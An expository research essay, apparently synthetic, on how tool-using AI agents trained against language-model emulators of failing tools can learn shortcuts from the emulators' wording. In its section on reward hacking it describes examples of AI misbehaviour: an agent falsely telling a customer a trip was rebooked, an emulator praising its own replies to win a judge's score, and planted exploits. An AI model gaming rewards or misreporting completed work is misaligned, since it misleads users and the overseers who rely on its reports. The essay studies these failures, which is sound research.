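# Shortcut learning from the style of tool faults written by language models

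## How a language model stands in for a failing tool

Here, an AI agent is a language model that does a task by calling tools, such as a search engine, a database or an airline's booking system, and reading their replies. These tools can fail. A server may time out, a record may be missing, or a reply may arrive with half its fields empty. Developers want agents that can recover, so they deliberately include failures in training. A second language model now often writes those failures, because this costs less and gives developers more control. The agent may then learn a shortcut, a rule that works only on failures with the second model's typical patterns, instead of learning to recover from failures in general.

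The agent works in a loop, which *CM2* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes formally. At each step the agent reasons over the whole history so far, then either answers the user or issues a call, which names a tool and gives its arguments. The tool's reply goes onto the end of the history, and the next step starts from there.

A customer asks a travel-booking agent to move a trip from Tuesday to Thursday. The agent calls a lookup tool with the reservation code QX7K2M, reads the flight and fare, searches Thursday's flights and calls a rebooking tool. If the lookup fails, the later steps depend on how the agent responds. The agent should try again after an outage of a few seconds, but if the code matches no reservation, retrying won't help and it should ask the customer. The fault kind is what is wrong together with what would fix it.

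Developers usually train such agents with reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task many times, and a program or a judging model gives each attempt a reward. The training algorithm then makes whatever the agent did in high-reward attempts more likely, though the reward doesn't indicate why those attempts worked.

The case for including faults is that idealized training environments prepare agents for calls that succeed at once, while real services time out or fail in part, as Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*. Small models cope worst with such failures. In *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested models on the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a standard test of tool use. They found that Claude Sonnet 4 went on to succeed in more than half of the cases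 where it had first hit an error. Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, did so in about a fifth, and often just repeated the invalid call.

### What the emulator receives and returns

Real tools are awkward to train with. *GTM* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists commercial search services that take between 0.73 and 14.84 seconds per query, and this kind of training can need millions of calls. Providers also charge for use and cap the rate. The trainer cannot choose when a real tool fails, for example by having it time out at the third step of a booking.

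An emulator is a language model that writes replies in place of a tool. Its input usually includes a description of the tool, the earlier calls and replies, and the agent's latest call. A trainer who wants a failure adds an instruction that specifies what should go wrong. The agent then reads the emulator's output as the tool's reply.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (Zuo, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes an unusually full prompt, with room for five parts: the emulator's task, the available actions, the starting state of the simulated system, some sample exchanges, and a "simulation instruction". One such instruction, for a Linux machine with 2 GB of free disk space, covers both a fault and its consequences in later replies. An installation should download normally, reach 100% on the progress bar and then fail during unpacking for lack of space. A disk-usage command should then show the temporary directory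 as full.

Because a language model samples its output, the same request can produce different replies. An emulator is therefore best written as a probability distribution:

p_E(o | h, a, k)

Here E is the emulator, o the reply, h the history (tool description included), a the agent's call and k the fault kind, with k = none for an ordinary success. The subscript E is needed because two emulators with the same history, call and fault kind may tend to produce quite different replies, one terse and the other chatty. Code can choose k by drawing it at random or by setting a fault at a fixed step. If the trainer leaves the choice to the emulator, a second distribution, p_E(k | h, a), determines when calls fail and how.

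### Three ways to make a fault

A trainer can produce a fault with plain code, with a language model that edits a real reply, or with a language model that writes the reply from scratch. Suppose the travel agent's lookup fails because of a brief outage, and a second call would succeed. The working tool would have returned the passenger's name, flight LH 1172 and a fare of €212. These are invented examples of what the agent might read instead.

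| How the trainer makes the fault | What the travel agent reads |
|---|---|
| Code inserts a fixed string | `ERROR 503: Service Unavailable` |
| A language model alters the real reply | `{"code": "QX7K2M", "passenger": "A. Ruiz", "flight": null, "fare": null, "note": "flight service timed out"}` |
| A language model writes the whole reply | `{"status": 503, "error": "The reservation system is temporarily unavailable due to high demand. Booking QX7K2M has not been affected. Please wait a few moments and try again."}` |

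Code is cheap to run and gives exact control over tool faults. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), which tests fault recovery on tasks that include travel booking, ran the tools as its own Python code so that a fault could be placed at a chosen step and nowhere else. The error messages can also come from real tool replies. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) replayed agents on nine public benchmarks and logged 177,700 tool replies, of which 24,510, about 14%, were errors. It sorted the errors into eight families and used code to substitute them for true replies at random, balancing the families so that rare errors came up often enough to learn from.

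A language model can stand in for a failing tool by altering a real reply. For example, the tool finds a reservation, and the model then corrupts part of the reply. In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) had a model produce failed, incomplete, misleading and redundant replies in this way. The trainer keeps the original reply, which makes scoring easier. *Controllable and Verifiable Tool-Use Data Synthesis for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this advantage. Its alterations include burying true replies in long system logs, and when a change leaves the correct call and final answer the same, a program can score an attempt just by comparing it with them.

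The appeal of having a language model write the whole reply is that it needs no working tool behind it. The emulator in *SynthTools* (2025) checks each call against the tool's configuration. If the call is invalid, the emulator returns a standard HTTP error code and a message about the first problem it finds. The 5,000-tool simulator in *CM2* uses a language model only when it has no recorded reply to replay.

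Zhang, Zhao and colleagues compared fixed error strings with model-written messages when training small agents to recover from their own wrong calls. In one version, every wrong call returned the same generic error string. In the other, a 32-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on about 2,000 examples, wrote a short diagnosis of each semantic error. On BFCL, the 8-billion-parameter agent scored 42.75% after ordinary reinforcement learning, 44.00% with the fixed string and 46.75% with the written messages. The 4-billion-parameter agent scored 36.38%, 37.25% and 40.87%, respectively.

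Agents learned more from the written errors, but the model that wrote them had the correct call in its input, so some of the gain may come from better hints rather than more realistic faults. These errors were also responses to the agents' own mistakes. An agent has something different to learn from a temporary outage, when its call was correct all along.

### From ToolEmu to trained simulators

Emulators were first used to test agents. ToolEmu (2023) used a language model to simulate a sandbox where researchers could look for risky behaviour without building the actual tools. In 2025, Simia extended the idea to training, using general-purpose reasoning models in place of the tools. Developers then began training models specifically to emulate tools.

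GTM, by Ren and colleagues, is a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on synthetic data for more than 20,000 tools. Its training examples of failure include no outages, only four kinds of bad call: a value of the wrong type, a missing argument, an unneeded argument, and an inappropriate value. Each comes with a message that explains the problem.

GTM did well as a substitute for a real search service. Agents trained on it peaked at a validation score of 0.418, against 0.424 for agents trained on the real service, and training took 5,255 seconds instead of 33,092. GTM had the correct answers during this training, which made its task easier. When GTM simulated a retrieval tool unlike anything in its training data, the agent's accuracy climbed to 0.34 by step 40 and then collapsed. Switching to the real tool after 30 steps avoided the collapse, and the agent then performed as well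 as one trained on the real tool throughout.

Qwen-AgentWorld, from the Qwen team at Alibaba, is far larger, with versions of 35 billion and 397 billion parameters. It covers seven kinds of environment, including tool servers, search engines, command lines and Android phones. The team drew on more than 10 million recorded interactions and trained the model in three stages. The model first learned how environments behave, then learned to reason explicitly about the next reply. In the final stage, reinforcement learning rewarded it for fidelity, judged mostly by a language model.

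As a side effect of that last stage, the emulator learned to praise its own output in its replies, with phrases to the effect that an operation had completed with every field correctly filled, because the judge scored such replies higher. Zuo and colleagues countered this with rule-based checks and stricter judging instructions. The episode illustrates how an emulator can pick up a verbal habit that has nothing to do with the tool it imitates, since no judge scores a real tool's replies.

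### What controlled perturbations bought

The strongest reason to train agents this way comes from the same work, in which Zuo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter agent on simulated tool servers, with the large Qwen-AgentWorld model as emulator. In one arm, the emulator only simulated the tools. In the other, it also received control instructions for each turn, derived from successful runs on real servers. These specified where to inject an error, which intermediate results to withhold, what format to use, and what final state counted as success. The possible perturbations included intermittent errors, results split over several pages, and batch operations that partly failed.

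They then tested the agents on real tools. MCPMark has 127 multi-step tasks that scripts check automatically; Tool Decathlon spans 32 software applications.

| Agent | MCPMark (%) | Tool Decathlon (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 21.5 | 32.4 |
| After uncontrolled simulation | 24.6 | 31.5 |
| After controlled simulation | 33.8 | 36.1 |

Uncontrolled simulation brought almost no improvement, while controlled simulation added 12.3 points on MCPMark. The faults' share of that gain is hard to judge because the control instructions also specified what the simulated world contained and how it should end up. Zuo and colleagues attribute the uncontrolled arm's poor result to a lack of such grounding. No arm had the grounding without the faults, so the comparison does not separate their effects.

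They also argue that testing on real tools eliminates the worry that the agent exploited artifacts of the simulator. That seems too strong. The result shows that much of what the agent learned carries over to real tools, but an agent can gain twelve points on average and still handle some faults by a rule that works only in the simulator.

The search experiment had no error messages. The emulator simulated a search engine in about 1,000 fictional worlds and was instructed to put only partial answers in its result snippets, so that the agent had to open the pages. On WideSearch, a benchmark in which agents compile tables from the real web, the agent's score for individual table entries rose from 34.0 to 50.3. An agent trained against a live search engine reached 45.6 in a comparison over the first 60 training steps. The experiment did not include a run without the partial-answer instruction,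 so the share of the gain due to withholding answers is unknown.

The two agents learned different habits, though. Both started out opening 2.5 pages per attempt. The agent trained on the emulator ended at 4.0, while the one trained on the live engine ended at 1.5, because real snippets often contained enough information. Opening more pages was a useful habit here, but it came from the emulator's sparse results, and training on the real search engine did not produce it.

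### How faithful the emulators are

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models, without extended reasoning, on 400 single tool calls from 167 environments. The benchmark gave each model the environment's full state and the tool's code, and compared its predictions with what the code did. The models predicted the resulting state correctly at least 97% of the time when a call changed nothing, but only 10% to 23% of the time when it changed something. Their replies often looked perfect even when the state was wrong. For example, a model emulating a rebooking tool could confirm the travel agent's Thursday flight but leave the Tuesday seat occupied. The models did better on failed calls, but there were only 20, so the evidence is thin. All seven correctly left the state alone, and six matched the error text exactly in 80% to 95% of cases. The seventh, Claude Sonnet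 4.6, matched it in 15%, because it tended to leave off the structured wrapper around the message.

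## What makes a cue a shortcut

An emulator's quirks, such as a missing wrapper around its error messages, do no harm until an agent comes to depend on them. This is a case of shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on tests drawn from the same source as the training data but fails on data that differ from it systematically.

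Their toy example is a small network that learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network sorts new pictures with the same layout well. When stars and moons can appear anywhere, it does no better than guessing, because it learned to use position rather than shape. Both gave the right answer on every training picture, so nothing in the data favoured shape, the rule the researchers intended.

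A medical case they cite is closer to fault emulators. A classifier detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token in the image, and to base its predictions partly on how common pneumonia was there. An emulator's stock phrases can reveal the kind of fault much as the token revealed the hospital.

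### A word that predicts the fault

A failure message m = (c, w) has content c and wording w. The content is what the message reports about the fault, such as a status code, the name of a missing field or a waiting time. The wording is whatever the writer could change while the fault stayed the same, including phrasing, layout and tone. The right action depends on the kind of fault, k. The agent should retry after a temporary outage and switch to another tool after a lasting one. It cannot see k, so it has to infer it from the message and from what happens next.

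Wording is useful in training when it shifts the odds of the fault kinds even for an agent that already knows the content:

P_train(k | c, w) ≠ P_train(k | c)

It is a shortcut when the agent acts on it and the link is missing in deployment:

P_deploy(k | c, w) = P_deploy(k | c)

Emulators create such links easily because the trainer's instruction usually specifies the fault kind k before the emulator writes anything. The reply o therefore depends directly on k, as in p_E(o | h, a, k). A real server that has just gone down seldom has information about how long the outage will last, so its message usually cannot reveal it.

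Suppose that half of the faults in training are passing and half are lasting. The emulator writes "temporarily" in 95% of the passing faults and 5% of the lasting ones. One agent learns to retry when it reads the word and to switch tools when it doesn't. Another ignores the word. It waits, retries once and then switches, which is right 90% of the time whoever wrote the message. (It goes wrong when, say, a passing outage outlasts the one wait.)

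| Rule | Right in training | Right where the word carries no information |
|---|---|---|
| Retry if the message contains "temporarily", otherwise switch | 95% | 50% |
| Wait, retry once, then switch | 90% | 90% |

Of 1,000 training faults, 500 are passing and 500 are lasting. The word appears in 475 of the passing faults, where the word-reader correctly retries, and is missing from 475 of the lasting faults, where it correctly switches. It is therefore right on 950 faults. If the word instead appeared in the same share q of both kinds, as it might with real tools, the word-reader would be right on 500q passing faults and 500(1 − q) lasting ones, a total of 500 for any q.

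Training therefore favours the worse rule, because the reward depends on the 95 and the 90 but not on the 50. The gap widens if the reward also penalises each extra call.

Combining the two rules would not help a more capable learner avoid the shortcut either. If the rules make mistakes independently, the word is right and the retry rule wrong on 9.5% of training faults, while the reverse happens on 4.5%. The learner therefore does better by following the word whenever the two disagree. Because the shortcut is the best policy in this training environment, we can explain it without assuming that the learner is lazy.

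The word need not become useless for the ranking to flip. If it appears in a share a of passing faults and b of lasting ones, the word-reader is right with probability

½ + (a − b)/2

In training, a − b is 0.90. The retry rule becomes the better rule when the difference drops below 0.80. Human programmers may well write "temporarily" a little more often when they expect a short outage, so some of the link could be real. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) separates correlations that exist in the world from those created by skewed sampling. An emulator can turn a weak real-world correlation into a nearly perfect one. A second emulator with a different style would change these numbers again.

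### Memorisation, reward hacking and legitimate cues

Several other things can look like a shortcut. The rules below are ones the travel-booking agent might learn.

| What the agent learned | New episodes, same emulator | Real tools |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised case: "for booking QX7K2M, look it up twice" | Fails | Fails |
| Shortcut: "retry if the message contains 'temporarily'" | Works | Fails |
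| Reward hack: "tell the customer the trip has moved, whatever the tool replied" | Earns reward, task undone | Task undone |
| Legitimate cue: "if no reservation matches the code, ask the customer for it again" | Works | Works |

Memorisation is the easiest to catch. A memorised answer fails on bookings that were not in training, so a developer who holds back some episodes for testing will notice. A shortcut still works on the held-back episodes because they come from the same emulator and have the same patterns of wording.

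Reward hacking means getting reward in an effective way that the designers did not intend. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides the cases into flawed rewards and environments with too few constraints, but acknowledges that the boundary is fuzzy. Geirhos and colleagues mention a program that paused Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing. The travel agent would be exploiting a flawed reward if it reported a rebooking that never happened and the judging model accepted the report. If it instead put a request for success in a call's arguments and the emulator returned a success, it would be exploiting an environment with too few constraints.

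One way to tell the two apart is to imagine the designer reading a single training episode. The designer would want to withdraw the reward for the false report. But if the agent reads "temporarily", retries and gets the booking, the designer would have no objection, because the agent did what the fault required and was scored correctly. The defect is in the agent's reason for retrying, and it shows up only when a different writer produces the faults.

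The word "shortcut" can be confusing because it is also used for reward hacking. *BAITBENCH* (2026) measures reward hacking, but it calls the optional exploits it plants in machine-learning tasks shortcuts. In 404 (59.3%) of the 681 runs that its judges labelled as hacks, the agent had identified the exploit or questioned its validity, so a monitor could often find signs of the hack in the agent's written reasoning. An agent that retries because an error message contains the word "temporarily" has no exploit to mention in its reasoning.

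Shortcut learning and reward hacking overlap in reward models, which are networks trained to score a model's output. *DynaCF* (2026) describes reward models that favour length, formatting or a confident tone over quality, and says that training against such a model can amplify the bias into reward hacking. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) treats reward hacking as shortcut learning inside the reward model. That description fits the Qwen-AgentWorld emulator that learned to praise its own replies, because the emulator exploited a shortcut in the judge. It does not fit the word-reader, which can arise even when a plain program checks the final booking and there is no reward model.

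A cue is legitimate if it still predicts the kind of fault when the replies come from real tools. A legitimate cue may be just as superficial as a shortcut, since matching "no reservation found" takes no deeper understanding than matching "temporarily".

### Why learners favour easy cues

In the worked example, the model relies on the word because doing so earns more reward. A model can also come to rely on a cue just because it is easier to learn. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this clearly in image classifiers. The researchers built a training set in which several cues predicted the label equally well, then checked which one the networks used. They named the set-up WCST-ML, after the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a clinical test of how flexibly people change the rule they use to sort cards.

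The pictures showed simple figures that varied in colour, scale, shape and orientation. In training, these cues always varied together. For instance, every picture with the first label might show a small red square, and every picture with the second a larger green ellipse. Any one cue was enough for a perfect score. The test pictures combined the cues differently. If a network gave a small green figure the first label, it was relying on scale rather than colour.

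All three types of network the researchers tested relied on colour far more than on any other cue, over ten random starting points each. Two of the types used colour so exclusively that they did no better than chance, one in three, when scored on any other cue. When the researchers removed colour from the set of matching cues, the networks relied on scale instead. Similarly, if a trainer deletes one telltale word from an emulator's messages, the agent might start relying on another.

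Scimeca and colleagues explain the order by simplicity. They looked for the smallest network that could learn each cue's labels almost perfectly. Colour took about 1,200 parameters, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600, while 273,000 were still too few for orientation. Far more settings of a network's weights implement a simple rule than a complicated one. The theory they draw on puts a bound on the probability that randomly chosen weights implement a function f, roughly

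p(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where K(f) is the length of the shortest description of f, and a and b are constants (unrelated to the shares above). Training is then more likely to end at a simple rule, because there are more of them to end at.

A network can favor an easy cue over a more accurate one. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity, meaning how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, meaning how easily a network can extract it. In synthetic data, they made one feature right 90% of the time and another right 85% of the time but 64 times as strong in the input. Small nonlinear networks relied on the weaker predictor more than a statistically optimal classifier would. The optimal classifier is a useful baseline because some reliance on a correlated cue can be correct. Linear networks showed little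 of this bias. If the finding carries over to agents, they could rely on the word "temporarily" even when a retry would predict the kind of fault better. The word is already in the reply, whereas the retry rule requires a wait, a second call and a comparison of the two results.

These results may well not carry over to language models, because they come from classifiers trained on pictures or synthetic numbers, and a language model starts out knowing a great deal about words. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, gave GPT-3 models labelled examples in which two features predicted the label equally well. The models had a strong bias towards using sentiment over shallow features such as punctuation. The easy cue for a language model may therefore be a meaningful one. "Temporarily" could still become a shortcut,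 because its meaning is exactly what it predicts.

The closest experiment on tool-using agents found a similar effect. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on 500 factual questions, which called for web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which called for a Python interpreter. They attached an irrelevant tag to only the factual questions during training, then added it to mathematics problems afterward. When the tag resembled a web-index label, the agent searched the web on 40.1% of grade-school problems with the tag, compared with 0.9% of the same problems without it. Its accuracy was similar, at 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without it, so a developer who checked only final answers would have missed the unnecessary searches.

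The meaning of the tags also mattered here. When Yang and colleagues attached tags that suggested programming to the factual questions, needless searches rose by at most 3.5 percentage points. The agent also learned to treat tags as a cue only for web search, which it had learned to use well, and not for Python, where its mathematics scores barely improved during training. An agent that is getting better at recovery may therefore be more likely to learn shortcuts than one that is learning nothing.

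They also varied how consistently one of the tags went with web search. On the harder mathematics set, a perfect correlation raised needless searches by 21.7 points, correlations of 90% and 80% raised them by about 12, and at 70% the effect was gone. The emulator in the worked example, at 95%, would be well inside the range where the shortcut forms. But they tested only one model, with one training run per condition, and put the tags in the user's question rather than in a tool's reply, so the results are better evidence that a threshold exists than of where it is.

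### Hard cases from real servers

Real servers also use the word "temporarily" in their error messages. The HTTP standard, as reproduced in devtool.tech's *503 Service Unavailable*, reserves status code 503 for a temporary overload or scheduled maintenance that will probably be resolved after some delay. In practice, servers send the message whatever the cause. The stock error page of nginx, a widely used web server, shows the same request to try again later however long the outage has lasted. A troubleshooting guide by Ubiq, a software vendor, lists application bugs, which waiting does not fix, among the causes of nginx's "503 Service Temporarily Unavailable" reply.

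This is the worked example with q = 1. Every outage message contains the word, so the word-reader always retries and is right for the half of outages that pass. The word also separates a server that is down from a reservation code that does not exist, so it is a legitimate cue for deciding whether to question the customer's code, but a shortcut for deciding how long to keep trying the tool. The definition of a shortcut therefore has to specify both the cue and the decision it is used for.

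A Retry-After header is a line in a server's reply that gives a number of seconds or a date. In a 503 response, it indicates when the service expects to be available again, according to http.dev's *Retry-After*. OpenAI's developer guide *Error codes* advises waiting at least that long. The header counts as content because it is a forecast about the fault itself, and an agent that follows it is using a legitimate cue as long as such forecasts are roughly right.

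An emulator can still turn the Retry-After header into a shortcut. If it adds the header to temporary faults and omits it from lasting ones, the agent can learn to react to the header's presence and ignore the wait time it gives. The standard makes the header optional, so its absence from a real server's response is only weak evidence that a fault will last. If the emulated service always recovers exactly at the stated time, the agent can learn to give up after one failed retry, which would be a mistake with any service that takes longer than it estimated.

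Some cues hold for only one provider. OpenAI returns status code 429 both when requests arrive too fast, which the agent can fix by slowing down, and when the credit balance is exhausted, which retrying can't fix. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* therefore tells developers to check the error's details before they retry. A more specific code, `credit_balance_exhausted`, identifies the second case, but other providers don't have to use it. Amazon's S3 storage service returns 503 to tell clients to slow down, as http.dev's *503 Service Unavailable* notes. OpenAI's own guide lists a "slow down" error under 503 in one version and under 429 in another.

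An agent that will only ever call OpenAI's service can legitimately rely on these codes. But if an agent is meant to work with any service and learned "429 means wait" from a provider that used the code only for rate limits, the rule is a shortcut because it leaves out which provider it applies to. A rule that includes this condition, such as "with this provider, this code means the balance is empty", is sound in both settings.

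### Whose deployment counts

The provider cases raise a general objection, which is that every useful regularity holds in some circumstances and fails in others, so the definition may count them all as shortcuts. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2026) argue that no function can generalise to every possible distribution of data, so requiring it to do so would make all correlations spurious. They reviewed 287 papers on the subject. The most common reason for calling a correlation spurious, given in 126 of them, was that it fails to generalise, but the researchers rarely specified to what. Only 12 papers relied on a causal definition.

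*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) connects the difficulty to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction". Any set of observations fits infinitely many generalisations, and the observations alone cannot determine which of them to apply to new cases. The article also notes that artifacts can be useful for prediction, as lens flares in photographs are. Being an artifact of the emulator therefore does not by itself make a cue a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues themselves grant that the intended solution depends on who is judging.

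The best reply is to accept that whether a cue is a shortcut depends on who is judging, and to specify who that is. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* takes this approach with bird photographs. The water behind a duck is a spurious feature if the task is to classify birds by their bodies, but a relevant one if the task is to classify them by habitat. In fault recovery, whether a cue is a shortcut depends on the intended deployment. A developer who will run the agent on one airline's booking system knows which servers will produce its error messages, so any cue that is reliable on that system is legitimate, even if it looks odd.

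The objection still partly holds for general-purpose agents, because nobody can list their future tools. But their developers do know that the training emulator will not write the replies in deployment. If programmers let similar models draft their error messages, some of the phrasing could carry over, and a little reliance on it would then be reasonable. Recovery skill is the ability to respond suitably to a fault whoever or whatever produced it, so it has to hold up when the writer changes and the kind of fault stays the same. This requirement is narrow enough to test, for example by rewriting a tool's interface without changing its behaviour. The retry rule has a good chance of passing, because a successful second call is evidence that the service is back, however the first error was worded.

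## Wording that gives the emulator away

An agent that retries whenever it reads "temporarily" depends on one emulator's vocabulary. Agents will develop such habits only if emulators have recognisable ways of writing and agents learn to rely on them as cues. Good experiments support the first condition, though mostly for ordinary prose. The best experiment on what agents learn involves simulated customers rather than failing tools.

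An emulator's signature consists of the habits of wording, format and timing that set its output apart from another emulator's or a real tool's. In the notation used earlier, emulators E and E′ have different signatures if, for the same history, call and fault kind,

p_E(o | h, a, k) ≠ p_E′(o | h, a, k)

Frequent use of "temporarily" would be part of an emulator's signature, as would a missing wrapper like the one that kept Claude Sonnet 4.6 from getting exact matches in EnvSimBench.

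### Telling language models apart

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to five chat models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They collected 11,000 replies from each model and used 10,000 of them to train a classifier to identify which model wrote a reply. They built the classifier by fine-tuning LLM2vec, a language model adapted to turn text into numerical vectors. It was right on 97.1% of the remaining replies, while guessing would be right 20% of the time. When it chose between only two models, its accuracy was always at least 97.2%.

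Closely related models were harder to tell apart, with accuracy of 59.8% for four sizes of Qwen2.5, against 25% for guessing. But the signatures remained recognizable across subjects. In a group of four small open models, a classifier trained on one collection of prompts still scored at least 88% on replies to three other collections.

To find out what the classifier relied on, Sun and colleagues altered the five chat models' replies in various ways and retrained it on each version.

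| What the classifier read | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Original replies | 97.1 |
| Punctuation and formatting removed | 95.1 |
| The remaining words in random order | 88.9 |
| Paraphrase by another model | 91.4 |
| Translation into Chinese | 91.8 |
| One-paragraph summary | 58.1 |
| Formatting only, with the text blanked out | 73.1 |

Word choice does much to identify a model, since shuffling the words lowered accuracy by only a few points. A much simpler classifier that used only single words and pairs of words still reached 85.5%. GPT-4o favoured "certainly" and "overall", while Claude favoured "according to" and "based on".

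Yet the classifier also did well on paraphrases and translations, where most of the original words were gone, so the models must differ in what they mention and how much detail they give, as well as in vocabulary. Rewording an emulator's fault messages would therefore leave some of the traits that identify it. If the emulator often reassures the agent that a booking is safe, a faithful paraphrase will contain the same reassurance.

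Sampling settings made little difference. The main one is temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. Near 0 the model almost always picks the likeliest next word, and at 1.0 it picks words according to its own probabilities. Sun and colleagues trained classifiers to guess the settings from the replies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The best accuracy was 59.6% for pairs of sampling methods, where guessing would give 50%, and 37.9% for five temperatures from 0 to 1, where guessing would give 20%. Temperature was therefore detectable, but much less so than the difference between two models.

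Signatures can also pass from one model to another through training. When the researchers fine-tuned two copies of a Qwen model, one on Llama's replies and the other on Gemma's, a classifier could tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time. When they fine-tuned a Llama and a Gemma model on the same ChatGPT dialogues, the classifier's accuracy dropped from 96.5% to 59.8%. An emulator trained on another model's text may therefore pick up that model's habits, and two emulators from different developers may write alike if they learned from the same source.

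### What survives in a one-line error

Most of those replies were chatty and fairly long, whereas a fault message may be only 20 words in a prescribed format. Some results suggest that short text is enough. Asking the four small models for one paragraph of at most 100 words lowered accuracy only from 96.3% to 93.0%, and the first token of a reply (a word or part of one) alone gave about 50%. But a chat reply often starts with a flourish such as "Certainly", while two emulators that write JSON will both start with a curly bracket.

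Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) found in *Every Model Leaves a Trace* that a reply can often be traced to the model that wrote it, even after paraphrasing. They gave about 800 open-ended prompts to one model from each of eight families. A simple classifier named the right model 81% of the time, against 12.5% for guessing. Accuracy fell to 56% after they had another model paraphrase every reply and then removed the opening and closing words, formatting, capitals and punctuation. When the classifier had only 50 words of the altered text, accuracy was between 22% and 27%, depending on which part of the reply the words came from.

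Accuracy also depended heavily on the type of task. A classifier trained on other collections of prompts recognised the writer of 95% of the advice and 85% of the explanations, but only 36% of the rewritten passages and 39% of the texts that merged supplied notes. Modarres and colleagues attribute this to the models having less freedom in the constrained tasks. Writing a fault message to a trainer's specification is closer to rewriting a passage than to giving advice, because the specification already determines most of the content. A single fault message is therefore likely to carry only a weak signature of the model that wrote it.

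But an agent has some advantages over that classifier. It trains on the emulator's own fault messages rather than other kinds of text, and it reads a lot of them. Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari (2025) prove in *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* that the error rates of their tests for a text's source shrink exponentially as the text gets longer. The same logic applies to a series of short messages. If the messages are independent and each favours the same writer over another by two to one, five of them together favour that writer by 32 to one.

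Studies of computer code show that terse, structured text can be distinctive. Commit messages, the notes programmers attach to code changes, are often as short as error messages. *AgenTag* (2026) reports that the typical commit message from OpenAI's Codex is 35 characters long, while Claude Code's is 231. Ghaleb (2026), in *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, used such habits and features of the code to identify which of five coding agents had submitted each of 33,580 proposed changes. The classifier achieved an F1 score, which balances misses against false alarms, of 97.2%. Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript*, could still identify which of 20 models had written a program after removing the comments and heavily transforming the code.

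These results probably overstate how distinctive a single error message would be. A proposed change contains much more text than one message, and coding products have built-in instructions. *AgenTag* reports that 97% of GitHub Copilot's submissions open with a commit called "Initial plan", which looks more like product design than a tendency of the model. Prompts also shape emulators' signatures.

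Some prompts give the emulator error messages that are almost ready to use. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) prompts an 8-billion-parameter emulator with samples such as "Error: Missing required parameter 'recipient' for tool 'send email'". If the emulator follows these samples closely, its errors will show little of the model's own style. But the agent will then see the prompt writer's few stock sentences repeatedly, and other tools will word the same faults differently.

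Other developers clean up the emulator's replies afterwards. *PhGPO* (2026) used a large Qwen model as the emulator and a program to strip common explanatory prefixes and markdown formatting, so that the replies looked more like a tool's output. This removes the most obvious signs of a language model but probably leaves most of its signature, since the classifier of Sun and colleagues lost only two points when punctuation and formatting were removed.

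All these studies measure how well a classifier can identify which model wrote a text. A fault-handling shortcut depends instead on wording that varies with the kind of fault, and an agent trained with one emulator can exploit that wording without knowing which model wrote it. A ten-word message may be too short to distinguish GPT-4.1 from Gemini but still contain the word "temporarily", which suggests that the fault will pass. Attribution accuracy shows that a link between wording and fault kind learned from one emulator may not hold for another, but it doesn't measure how strong that link is.

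### An agent that learned its simulated customer

The clearest evidence that agents adapt to a particular language model's habits comes from *LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026), though its experiment concerns simulated users rather than emulated faults. LOGIGEN generates training tasks in which an agent serves customers under a company's rules. Only the customer is simulated by a language model. The tools use a real database, so their replies, including structured error messages, come from software.

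Zeng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model in two separate runs, with DeepSeek-V3.2 simulating the customer at temperature 0.1 in one and 1.0 in the other. At intervals they tested both agents on τ²-Bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks in retail, airline and telecom. Each test had two versions, one with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer and one with GPT-4.1, which was not used in training.

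During training, the reward of the agent with the low-temperature customer rose faster and ended higher. Its test scores stayed high throughout when DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer, but with GPT-4.1 its score on the retail tasks peaked at around 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. The agent trained at temperature 1.0 earned less reward in training, but its scores with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved, and it eventually overtook the other agent.

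In LOGIGEN, the same agent got worse with the same GPT-4.1 customer as training went on, while it did as well as ever with DeepSeek-V3.2. Something it learned late in training hurt it with GPT-4.1 but not with DeepSeek-V3.2. An agent may also do worse with a new customer simply because that customer is harder to serve. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes a case in which agents' success dropped sharply when a model trained on real conversations replaced an overly cooperative GPT-4o as the user. Difficulty of that kind would have lowered the LOGIGEN agent's scores with GPT-4.1 from the start of training.

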